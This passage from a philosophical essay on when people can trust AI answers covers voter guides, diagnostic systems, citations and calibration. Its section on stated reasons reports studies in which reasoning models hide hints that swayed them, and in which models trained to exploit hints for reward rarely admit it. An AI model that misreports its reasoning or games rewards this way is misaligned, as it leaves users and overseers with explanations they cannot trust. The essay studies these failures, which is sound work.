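A belief that meets the condition in the first step is a *safe belief*. An outcome is "safe" here if it could not easily fail to occur, which has nothing to do with danger from AI. A man watching television in his penthouse is safe from a fatal fall, while a thrill-seeker hanging from the outside of the building is not, even if his grip holds.

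Pritchard uses a parachute to distinguish safety from reliability, which he understands as simply how often something succeeds. The parachute opens 99% of the time, but a design flaw makes it nearly fail each time somebody pulls the cord. He argues that no one should trust it despite its good record, and that skydivers carry a second parachute for this reason. A car that barely starts every morning is untrustworthy in the same way.

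He uses a lottery to connect safety with knowledge. Suppose you hold a ticket and conclude from the long odds alone that it has lost. You are almost certainly right, but he argues that you don't know it, because you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. A friend who tore up the ticket because of the odds would seem to be making a mistake. You would know the ticket had lost if you had read the result in a respected newspaper, which takes great care to print the right numbers.

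Pritchard supports his claim about AI by pointing to hallucinations and to what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". In Pritchard's view, a chatbot that gives a false answer is neither trying to be accurate, as a mistaken expert is, nor aware that the answer is false, as a liar is. Its answers are usually true because it has been trained to imitate how experts respond, but it isn't concerned with truth, so it also produces false answers easily and in unexpected places. On this view, a voter who believes the right polling date only because a chatbot supplied it has a true belief from a reliable source but still doesn't know when to vote.

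### Does a voter need a safe belief?

The parachute example gives no clear reason to care about near-failures as well as actual failures. Anyone would refuse a parachute that failed once in a hundred jumps, whatever the cause, because a failure would kill them. A second parachute makes sense for the same reason. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 jumps.

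The lottery is a better case. The chance that a ticket wins may well be smaller than the chance of a newspaper misprint, yet most people would still say that only someone who reads the result in the newspaper knows the ticket lost. Frequency of error alone can't explain that. Some philosophers still reject the safety condition. Stephen Hetherington, who has debated the matter with Pritchard, defends the view that knowledge can include luck, and Orestis Palermos has argued that on some readings of "reliable", a reliable source is automatically safe.

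Even if knowledge requires safety, warranted trust may not. Suppose a voter had excellent evidence that a chatbot was right about polling hours 999 times in 1,000. She would have good grounds for turning up at the hour it gave her, whether or not her belief counted as knowledge. The torn ticket example doesn't undermine this. However one defines knowledge, tearing up a ticket is foolish because you lose nothing by keeping it and it could be worth millions.

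People ordinarily think that a voter can learn the date of an election from a neighbour, even though the neighbour could easily have misremembered it. Pritchard can reply that the neighbour was trying to be accurate. But whether a source cares about the truth is separate from how easily it could have been wrong. A good thermometer has no concern for the truth and could hardly be wrong about the temperature, while a sincere neighbour with a poor memory could be wrong about almost anything. So even if chatbots are indifferent to the truth, it does not follow that they are unsafe sources. Somebody has to find out how easily they err, and the answer may differ between the date of a national election and the candidates for a county office.

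Pritchard accepts that checking changes the verdict, so a voter who confirms the chatbot's list with the state's lookup tool may well end up with knowledge. The verdict is less clear when the product does the checking. Google told the Post that AI Mode automatically corroborates its claims against trusted data, which resembles a newspaper checking the lottery numbers before it prints them. If such a process worked well, the voter's belief could be safe even though she had checked nothing herself. It evidently did not work well enough in October, when AI Mode put a Maryland address in the wrong district and listed a congressman who had announced his retirement in January. Searching the web is also not the same as checking. ChatGPT searched before it placed Burke County in the wrong district, and the mistake came from the search.

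### Asking the same easy question again

It is usually hard to observe how easily a source could have been wrong. With a language model, one can at least repeat the question, because its output is partly random and the answer may differ each time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from Google, did this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants that change such things as the names, the order of the clauses or the look of the picture.

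They put every question to each of 18 models six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

If one of six answers to a question is wrong, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is 5/15, or one third, so a single error lowers the result sharply. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a group gives the chance that all sixteen answers, four to each question, are correct. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. On the sixteen-answer measure, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

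Some of that drop is arithmetic, as with the ten claims in a voter guide. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all sixteen right just 61% of the time. The models did much better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Only the questions it sometimes got right resemble the parachute that nearly fails, and GPT-6.2 Astra had hardly any of them. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try and right four times running on the same question 97.5% of the time, so when it answered correctly, it would almost always have done so again. This counts against Pritchard's view, at least for questions of this sort.

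The consistent mistakes are hard for users to notice, though, because the model may answer similar questions correctly. When one of the twelve best models made mistakes in a group of four questions, in 61% to 85% of cases it got only one question wrong and answered the other three correctly every time. Someone who had tested it on those three, as people test a new source on questions they can already answer, would have had no warning. Checking with another company's chatbot might not have helped either. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

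Longer reasoning made some models less fragile. Gemini 4 Carbon's sixteen-answer score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5% when it reasoned longer, but its score on visual tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. How easily a model errs therefore depends on the task and on how the company runs the model.

These results provide little direct evidence about voter guides, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that at least one earlier model had failed, they allowed no web search, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading pictures. Volunteers answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, but nobody asked them each question sixteen times, so no human score is comparable to the 86%. The method would transfer easily to voter guides, though. A researcher could request the guide for one address sixteen times, in slightly different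 words, and count how often every version named the right district. That would measure what Pritchard cares about far better than a single pass through the counties.

### Why models guess, and whether they admit ignorance

A source that is sometimes wrong is much easier to use if it indicates which answers are doubtful. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. These rates alone don't show that hedging by Anthropic's models is a more useful warning, because the researchers did not count how often each model hedges when it is right. If Claude hedged in 39% of its correct answers too, the hedging would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and a reader could ignore it.

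The reader wants *calibration*, a match between a source's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated chatbot gives deadlines with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct. It need not be very accurate overall. A chatbot that knew only half the deadlines in the country would still be useful if it were sure of those and openly unsure of the rest, because the voter would know which ones to look up. Writing "Here's what I can confirm" before naming two people who were not running for the Senate is an extreme failure of calibration.

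Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) how training can produce such confidence. A model can learn spelling and grammar by predicting text because they follow patterns, but no pattern reveals an obscure person's birthday. A model that hasn't learned the date can still produce a plausible one. The same presumably goes for the candidates for superintendent in Wyoming. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but they argue that the usual tests don't reward that answer, much as a school exam without penalties for wrong answers encourages students to guess.

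The incentive is easy to work out. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so it should guess even when *p* is tiny. Now let a wrong answer cost *w* points. Guessing is then worth

$$p - w(1-p)$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). If a wrong answer costs one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. To make it hold back below 90%, the penalty has to be nine points. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) makes the same complaint, that most benchmarks reward guessing and so reinforce overconfidence in post-training, and introduces a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals.

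The newest results on that test are encouraging. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so these two models nearly always decline when they lack the answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, so a model does not need broad knowledge to be good at declining questions it can't answer.

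Models can rank differently on the two measures, which matters for trust. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%. It answers only 1.2% of all questions wrongly, so about 98% of the answers it gives are correct. Suppose another model gets 79% right but answers half of the rest wrongly. Only about 88% of its answers are correct. Someone who can check every answer might prefer the second model, but someone who will rely on the answers without checking them should prefer the first.

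Artificial Analysis's test deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so a model can expect to gain by guessing whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Voting information needs a stricter standard. A chatbot should give a deadline only when it is very likely to be right, because a wrong date can keep someone from voting, while after an "I don't know" she can find the date on an official website in a few minutes. By that standard, the chatbots that left out the congressional district served the voter better than those that named a wrong one. A link to the state's lookup tool at the top of the guide would have been better still, because she would have seen it before reading about the candidates.

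## AI diagnosis: when a layperson should defer to a system that outperforms doctors

A patient who doubts an AI system's diagnosis can't check it on an official website, as a voter can check a chatbot's answer about a deadline. She would normally ask a doctor, but on some kinds of case an AI system now does much better than doctors. Should she *defer* to the system, which to philosophers means adopting its view in place of her own judgement?

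Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published on 22 October, the same day the results appeared in *Science*, reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

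Medical AI models usually receive all of a patient's symptoms, test results and scans at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. In this study, the system had to gather that information itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. Each case opens with two or three sentences, for instance that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what is requested. If the original doctors never ran a requested test, this model generates a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one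 to order. A third model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, since the treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

MAI-DxO is a single language model playing five doctors. One ranks the three likeliest diagnoses, another picks tests, and a third argues against whatever the others favour. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the work.

### What simulated cases can show

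In a simulation, the doctors and the AI system see the same patients, and each case has a known correct diagnosis, which ordinary practice often lacks. Nori and colleagues also held back the 56 most recent cases while they built the system. Most were published after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the earlier cases, so its accuracy probably did not come from memorized answers.

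But nobody in the simulation had to examine a patient or take a history from someone who was frightened. The hard cases also included nobody who was healthy or had something harmless, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 people with a certain kind of tiredness have a serious blood disease. A system that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly raises the alarm for 5% of everyone else, will alarm about 500 people who don't have the disease, so fewer than one in fifty of the people it alarms will have it. I made up the 5% for illustration, but a test in which every patient is seriously ill cannot measure the real figure. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary medicine, though people in an emergency department are probably still sicker than people typing their symptoms into a phone.

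The comparison also put the doctors at some disadvantage. The 21 in the earlier version were all generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. This matters a great deal to a hospital deciding whether to replace a team of specialists, but less to a patient whose only alternative is a ten-minute appointment with a generalist.

Other evidence suggests that the simulation does not fully explain the advantage. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's older o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases. It still recommends using such models only alongside doctors until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. Microsoft plans such a study with Beth Israel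 Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### When the system and the doctor disagree

Suppose a patient gets one diagnosis from the system and a different one from a generalist. If the published rates hold for her kind of case, she can calculate which to prefer. In 100 of the hard cases, the system is right in 83 and the doctor in 36. The doctor can be right in at most the 17 cases the system gets wrong, plus 19 that the system also gets right. That leaves 64 cases in which only the system is right. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the system in at least 64 of 81 cases, or 79%, however their mistakes overlap. For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives at least 53 of 73, or about 73%.

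Linda Zagzebski's *preemption thesis*, from her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, holds that if people have good reason to think an authority is more likely to be right than they are, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons on the matter, not be added to them as one more piece of evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out the "track-record" argument for this view, which is that deferring only partly risks lowering one's accuracy. Suppose a system gets about eight in ten emergency diagnoses right, and a patient overrules it whenever she has a bad feeling about its answer. If her feelings are unrelated to its mistakes, about eight in ten of the diagnoses she rejects will be correct.

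One critic is Jennifer Lackey, who devised the example of the creationist teacher. She worries about people whose community has taught them to trust a corrupt authority. If the authority's word replaces all their own reasons, they have no way to notice when it tells them something monstrous. She and other defenders of the *total evidence view* think hearers should give an expert's opinion a lot of weight but consider it along with everything else they know.

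One of Nori and colleagues' cases tests the two views well. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. Suppose instead that nobody had asked and the patient had read o3's conclusion. A strict reading of preemption wrongly implies that he should believe antibiotics made him ill and set aside the fact that he drank sanitiser.

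A defender of preemption can reply that an authority's verdict replaces only the reasons the authority has already taken into account. This seems to me the right reply, and it brings the two views much closer together. Let *D* be the diagnosis, *V* the system's verdict and *F* a fact the patient knows. If the system knew *F* and weighed it properly, then

$$P(D \mid V, F) = P(D \mid V)$$

and the patient who counts *F* again on her own account is counting it twice. If the system never learned *F*, the two probabilities may be very different. Weighing all the evidence correctly therefore amounts to preemption in the first situation and not in the second.

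Deciding whether to defer is harder when the patient knows a relevant fact but doesn't realize it matters. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, describes a patient who had been falling over and bruising easily for months, with weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet containing little fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy. A patient typing these symptoms into a chatbot might easily leave out the operation. On the total evidence view she should take it into account, but she doesn't know how much weight to give it, or that it deserves any. She can tell the system about it and ask again. Unlike a patient in a doctor's office, she can usually scroll up and see exactly what she has told it.

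### Lange's conditions

Lange turns the total evidence view into a rule that a user could follow. By default, the user should defer to a system that is demonstrably in a much better position than she is to get the answer right. She should withhold or revisit that deference if the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees, or if she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not take into account.

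The sanitiser and the bypass both fall under the last of these conditions. A specialist's disagreement might trigger the third, but a generalist's may not, because a doctor who is right 36% of the time on the hard cases is not comparably reliable. The condition about validated areas is the most likely to stop an ordinary user from deferring, since a good score on baffling hospital cases doesn't validate the system for mild tiredness at home.

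Lange presents this as an alternative to preemption, but the user still defers when none of the four conditions holds, so in practice it is preemption with exceptions. I don't count that against it, because a layperson can at least try to judge whether the four conditions hold, whereas she has no sensible way to decide that the system's diagnosis deserves a weight of 0.8 and her own hunch 0.2.

He thinks that few current systems qualify for default deference. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies. Narrow systems for reading medical images come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let doctors question odd results. A general chatbot that answers questions on many subjects is much further from qualifying.

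### How a novice can judge an expert

Lange's rule assumes that the user can recognise an authority. In a 2001 paper, "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree about something she doesn't understand. He identified five kinds of evidence she might use, some of which are more useful than others when the expert is a language model.

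A patient can listen to the experts' arguments, but she can't judge most of the premises. Goldman suggested that she might instead notice indirect signs, such as which expert has a ready answer to every objection. This sign is nearly useless with a chatbot, which always has a ready answer. She can still check whether the explanation covers all her symptoms. If the diagnosis is a nerve disorder that explains her weak legs but not her bleeding gums, that should bother her even if she has never heard of scurvy, which could explain both.

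Agreement among other experts helps only if they are to some degree independent. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand of them add no evidence that he is right, because they would agree with him either way. One model plays all five doctors in MAI-DxO, so a patient should not count their consensus as five opinions, even though having them argue does seem to improve the result. Different companies' models also make some of the same mistakes, as Google's tests with easy questions showed. A human doctor gives a better second opinion, provided she forms her view before seeing the AI's.

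Credentials are other experts' judgements of an expert's competence. Models do very well on medical licensing exams, but a licence is stronger evidence of competence in a person, because someone who passed the exam has also spent years on wards supervised by senior doctors. Nori and colleagues point out that such exams present the facts in a neat summary, so they can hide a tendency to settle on a diagnosis too early. Publication in *Science* is a better credential, but it applies to the system the researchers tested, not to whichever model the patient has on her phone.

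Goldman also advises novices to look for interests and biases. A model has no career to protect and earns no fee if it recommends an operation, but its owner may profit from particular answers. Microsoft created the system, the test and the comparison with doctors, which is a reason to want the results of the hospital study.

The remaining source of evidence is the track record, which Goldman considered perhaps the best one for a novice. He pointed out that someone who knows no astronomy can't follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens. A vitamin C test can check a diagnosis of scurvy in the same way. Track records still work well as evidence about AI models, and in some ways better than they do for people, because researchers can test every model on the market on the same 304 cases, whereas almost nobody knows how often their own doctor is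 right. But a patient has too few illnesses to compile such a record herself, so she has to rely on someone else's report of it.

### A reliable system in the hands of a patient

Even an excellent record only describes the system's own performance, while a patient acts on her understanding of a conversation with it. Andrew Bean and colleagues measured this gap in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 preprint later published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked.

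When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Both the users and the model made mistakes. Users left out important details, and when the model mentioned the right condition, they didn't always include it in their answer. In one scenario, two users described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

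The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024, and current ones know more medicine. But these models already identified nearly 95% of the conditions correctly, so a lack of medical knowledge was not what held people back. A system that asks for the missing detail, as MAI-DxO did with the hand sanitiser, would help. It is still unclear whether that works with real patients, because in Microsoft's simulation a language model answered the questions in clinical language. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, which did not predict how the human users would fail. The Boston study should be a much better test, since patients will talk to the system themselves.

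Another danger is that people accept the system's wrong answers. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers by accuracy. The participants couldn't reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. Even when the model's answers were inaccurate, participants rated them about as trustworthy as the doctors' and said they would be inclined to follow them.

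Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors too. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians trained in using AI worked through cases with help from a language model. Those who saw some deliberately wrong recommendations scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw only sound ones. A doctor who reads the chatbot's answer before forming their own view may therefore be less likely to catch its mistakes than the patient expects.

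Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran similar experiments in 2026 with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. They secretly controlled whether the AI assistant was right. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered their accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it made errors.

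These results are usually taken as evidence of overreliance, and they are, but they don't show that people would be better off without the assistant. If it is right with probability *a*, access changes a person's expected accuracy by

$$25a - 15(1-a)$$

percentage points, which is positive whenever *a* is above 0.375. With a system that is right 80% of the time, the expected gain is 17 points. What the experiments do show is that people are poor at picking out the wrong answers, which is the skill that both the total evidence view and Lange's exceptions require of them. That is some support for Zagzebski, at least where the system is very good and the patient has told it everything. It is also a reason to want calibrated systems.

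### Advice that has no answer key

Many of the questions people ask AI assistants have no definitive test. A blood test can settle whether someone has scurvy, but nothing comparable can settle whether to have a knee operation now or try physiotherapy first. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging advice on such questions by how well it holds up when the question changes. They use "warrant" in a narrower sense than philosophers usually do, to mean the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support.

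One of their examples is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Their procedure puts the same question to the model ten more times. It then swaps the order of the options, or asks which is worse, which should not change the preference. Next come narrower versions of the question, such as one about engineering students, and finally broader or neighbouring ones, such as one about pupils in high school. The point at which the recommendation first flips decides its category:

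| Where the model changes its recommendation | Category |
|---|---|
| Same question repeated or reworded | No warrant |
| Narrower version of the question | Conditional warrant |
| Broader or neighbouring question only | Basic warrant |
| Nowhere | Strong warrant |

Basic warrant is enough for the person asking about college students. If the answer is different for high-school pupils, it follows only that she shouldn't pass the advice on to her younger brother.

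Vardi and Sedoc had to validate the method indirectly because there were no correct answers to compare against. They put 100 questions to seven models and asked roughly twenty people for their own choice on each. People tended to agree with one another more when the category was stronger. This held for all seven models and was statistically significant for six. They also tested six models on 40 questions that experts had already sorted into the four categories. For all six, the method's average category rose or stayed the same as the experts' category got stronger. The categories also provided information that was missing from the models' stated confidence.

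People can agree on something false, though, and a model that has learned a common prejudice from human writing could repeat it every time. Google's researchers found many easy questions that a model got wrong all six times. An unstable answer is more informative than a stable one. If a model given the same facts recommends surgery on Monday and physiotherapy on Tuesday, its recommendation is hardly a reason to do either. But a single flip is enough for "no warrant", and a model with an independent 2% chance of flipping on each try would flip at least once in 14 tries about a quarter of the time. It is therefore worth knowing how often the answer flipped as well as whether it did.

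A patient can do a rough version of this at home. She can ask about her knee in a new chat with the options reversed, then ask again, adding her age, job, other illnesses and the operation she had years ago. If the advice changes when she mentions the operation, she has learned that it matters and can raise it with her doctor.

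## Stated reasons and cited sources: what a user can check

A patient who is unsure about a chatbot's advice can also ask for its reasons and sources. Many assistants add links unprompted, so a voter who asks about a Senate race may get an answer that cites what looks like a local newspaper. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of such citations in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's analysts collected 168 election answers from seven chatbots. Of these answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site styled as local news. Only one answer identified a site as partisan.

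Two of these sites targeted Alaska's Senate race. A local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, reported that the company American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. Readers could not have learned this from the sites' names. The Juneau Independent also had to explain that it had nothing to do with The Alaska Independent.

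ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. These percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot, which would be 17 answers for ChatGPT and 7 for Grok. That gap is probably real, but the gap between Claude's 12 and Gemini's 10 could easily be chance. The questions involved twelve partisan sites that NewsGuard had selected, so chatbots probably cite such sites less often when answering ordinary election questions. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the chatbots may have cited left-leaning sites more often simply because more of their material was available.

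NewsGuard has an interest in the result. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and POLITICO, which published the audit, did not repeat the test. But NPR found a similar result with a different set of sites. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited a network of fake local outlets in 19 answers about close House races, about half the total. When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan". It linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

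Companies can do something about this. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites in that network. But Gemini still cited partisan sites in 41.7% of its answers in NewsGuard's audit, so whatever protected it from that network did not work against others.

### When a link is a reason to believe

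A citation helps a user only if the source supports the claim and the user can judge the source. Even specialised tools often fail to provide supporting sources. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses a test by Magesh and colleagues of three AI products for legal research that link their answers to legal sources. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the queries. Some answers cited cases that do not exist, and others cited real cases that did not support the claim.

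A lawyer can detect an invented case by looking it up. To detect a misused one, she has to find the passage, work out whether it was part of the court's ruling or only a side remark, and check that it is still good law. The tenant with the missing deposit could do at most the first of these. If wrong answers include links as often as right ones and the tenant cannot evaluate the links, their presence should not make her any more confident.

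The Beacon shows how a link can support only part of a claim. ChatGPT wrote that McCann had published the most detailed plan. He may well have published a detailed plan, and the site may describe it accurately, but nobody can establish that it was the most detailed from a site that covers one candidate. A voter who clicked the link would have found articles about the plan and might have considered the matter settled.

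She would not have found out who was behind them either. The Beacon says it covers Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but NPR could not identify its operators. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes a similar problem with the California Courier, which has links to a conservative group. The Courier's Facebook page says "Our mission is transparency", but its website does not disclose who owns it. If reporters can't find the owner after days of work, a voter making a quick check is unlikely to.

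Chatbots do better against plain falsehoods. They did surprisingly well on 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard researchers based on false stories from China, Russia and Iran. A chatbot can find other sources that contradict a false story, but sixteen flattering articles about a state legislator may contain nothing false. This fits the study that Bloomberg reported, in which Forum AI judged that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, although only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the answers therefore seem to have failed on bias or sources without getting a fact wrong.

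### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A user can also ask for the reasoning behind an answer. Many current models are *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. If that reasoning is a *faithful explanation*, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer, the user can check it for bad reasons.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025. Young (2026) describes their experiment in *Lie to Me* and repeats it on more models. Chen's team took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests and added six kinds of hints, such as an expert's opinion or a tag that seemed to contain the answer key. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended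 to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation was not a sign of a complete one. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little and then stopped helping. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young put 498 questions to 12 models that anyone can download. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to it. Another model, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a lot:

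| What the hint said | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models did worst on the hints that most resemble ordinary conversation. Users often mention what an expert thinks or what the chatbot told them earlier, but they rarely supply a stolen answer key.

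These rates depend heavily on how one counts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice what Chen's team found, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. A second scoring method, which accepted any mention of the professor, raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3% on the same cases. The judge had required the reasoning to depend on him. So the models apparently often mentioned his opinion without presenting it as the reason for their answers.

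Most users read only the final answer, where models acknowledged the hint much less often. A rough keyword search found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a model that had learned to keep its answers short would produce a similar one. In either case, someone who reads only the answer gets a justification that omits the deciding factor.

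According to work from late 2026, written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity directly. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes causal tracing, in which researchers alter that activity partway through a calculation to see which pieces of information decide the result. As of December 2026, such methods are useful but not dependable enough to rely on alone, and ordinary users don't have them.

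An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument. Suppose the assistant tells the tenant that a landlord has 30 days to return a deposit, that she moved out on 1 March and that it is now May. She can check all three claims, and if they are right, the deadline has passed, however the assistant arrived at its answer. Faithfulness matters more when the conclusion depends on weighing considerations against each other. An assistant might give a patient four reasons to choose physiotherapy over a knee operation. Even if she confirmed all four, she wouldn't know whether it had recommended physiotherapy because she mentioned that surgery frightened her.

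### Does a reliable source need to explain itself?

Some philosophers think that a user can do without explanations. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended *computational reliabilism*, a view they developed for computer simulations. A large simulation takes so many steps that no one could follow them all. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists may still believe its results if it reliably produces true ones, and that they can have evidence of its reliability without following the steps. Scientists can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements. They can also check whether the results hold under small changes in the assumptions, look at how similar simulations have performed, and draw on expert knowledge.

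A defender can add that people are opaque too, and that if unfaithful explanations ruled out trust, nobody could trust a human expert either. Hardwig's layperson believes a physicist whose evidence he could never follow, and people's explanations of their own choices may be no more faithful than a model's. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that position had affected their choice.

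The usual reply is that a reliability rate is an average, and users need to know when a generally reliable source is failing. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of election questions right. A voter in western Michigan wants to know how it does on races like hers, where a site like the Beacon may supply much of the recent text. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the *generality problem*. Any answer belongs to many groups of answers, each with its own reliability, and reliabilists need to specify which group counts. The problem is less serious for a bridge simulation, because engineers know in advance which questions they will use it to answer. People ask a chatbot about anything, and its maker may replace the model before anyone has finished testing it.

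A warning could meet this need without an explanation. Suppose a fraction *r* of a system's answers are right, and it attaches a warning to a fraction *s* of its wrong answers and *f* of its right ones. Among the answers without a warning, the share that are right is

$$\frac{r(1-f)}{r(1-f) + (1-r)(1-s)}$$

If *r* is 0.9, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, about 98% of the answers without a warning are right, compared with 53% of those with one. The user can therefore use the warning to decide which answers to look up, even if she doesn't know what triggers it. If *s* and *f* are equal, answers with and without a warning are equally likely to be right, so the warning doesn't help her decide.

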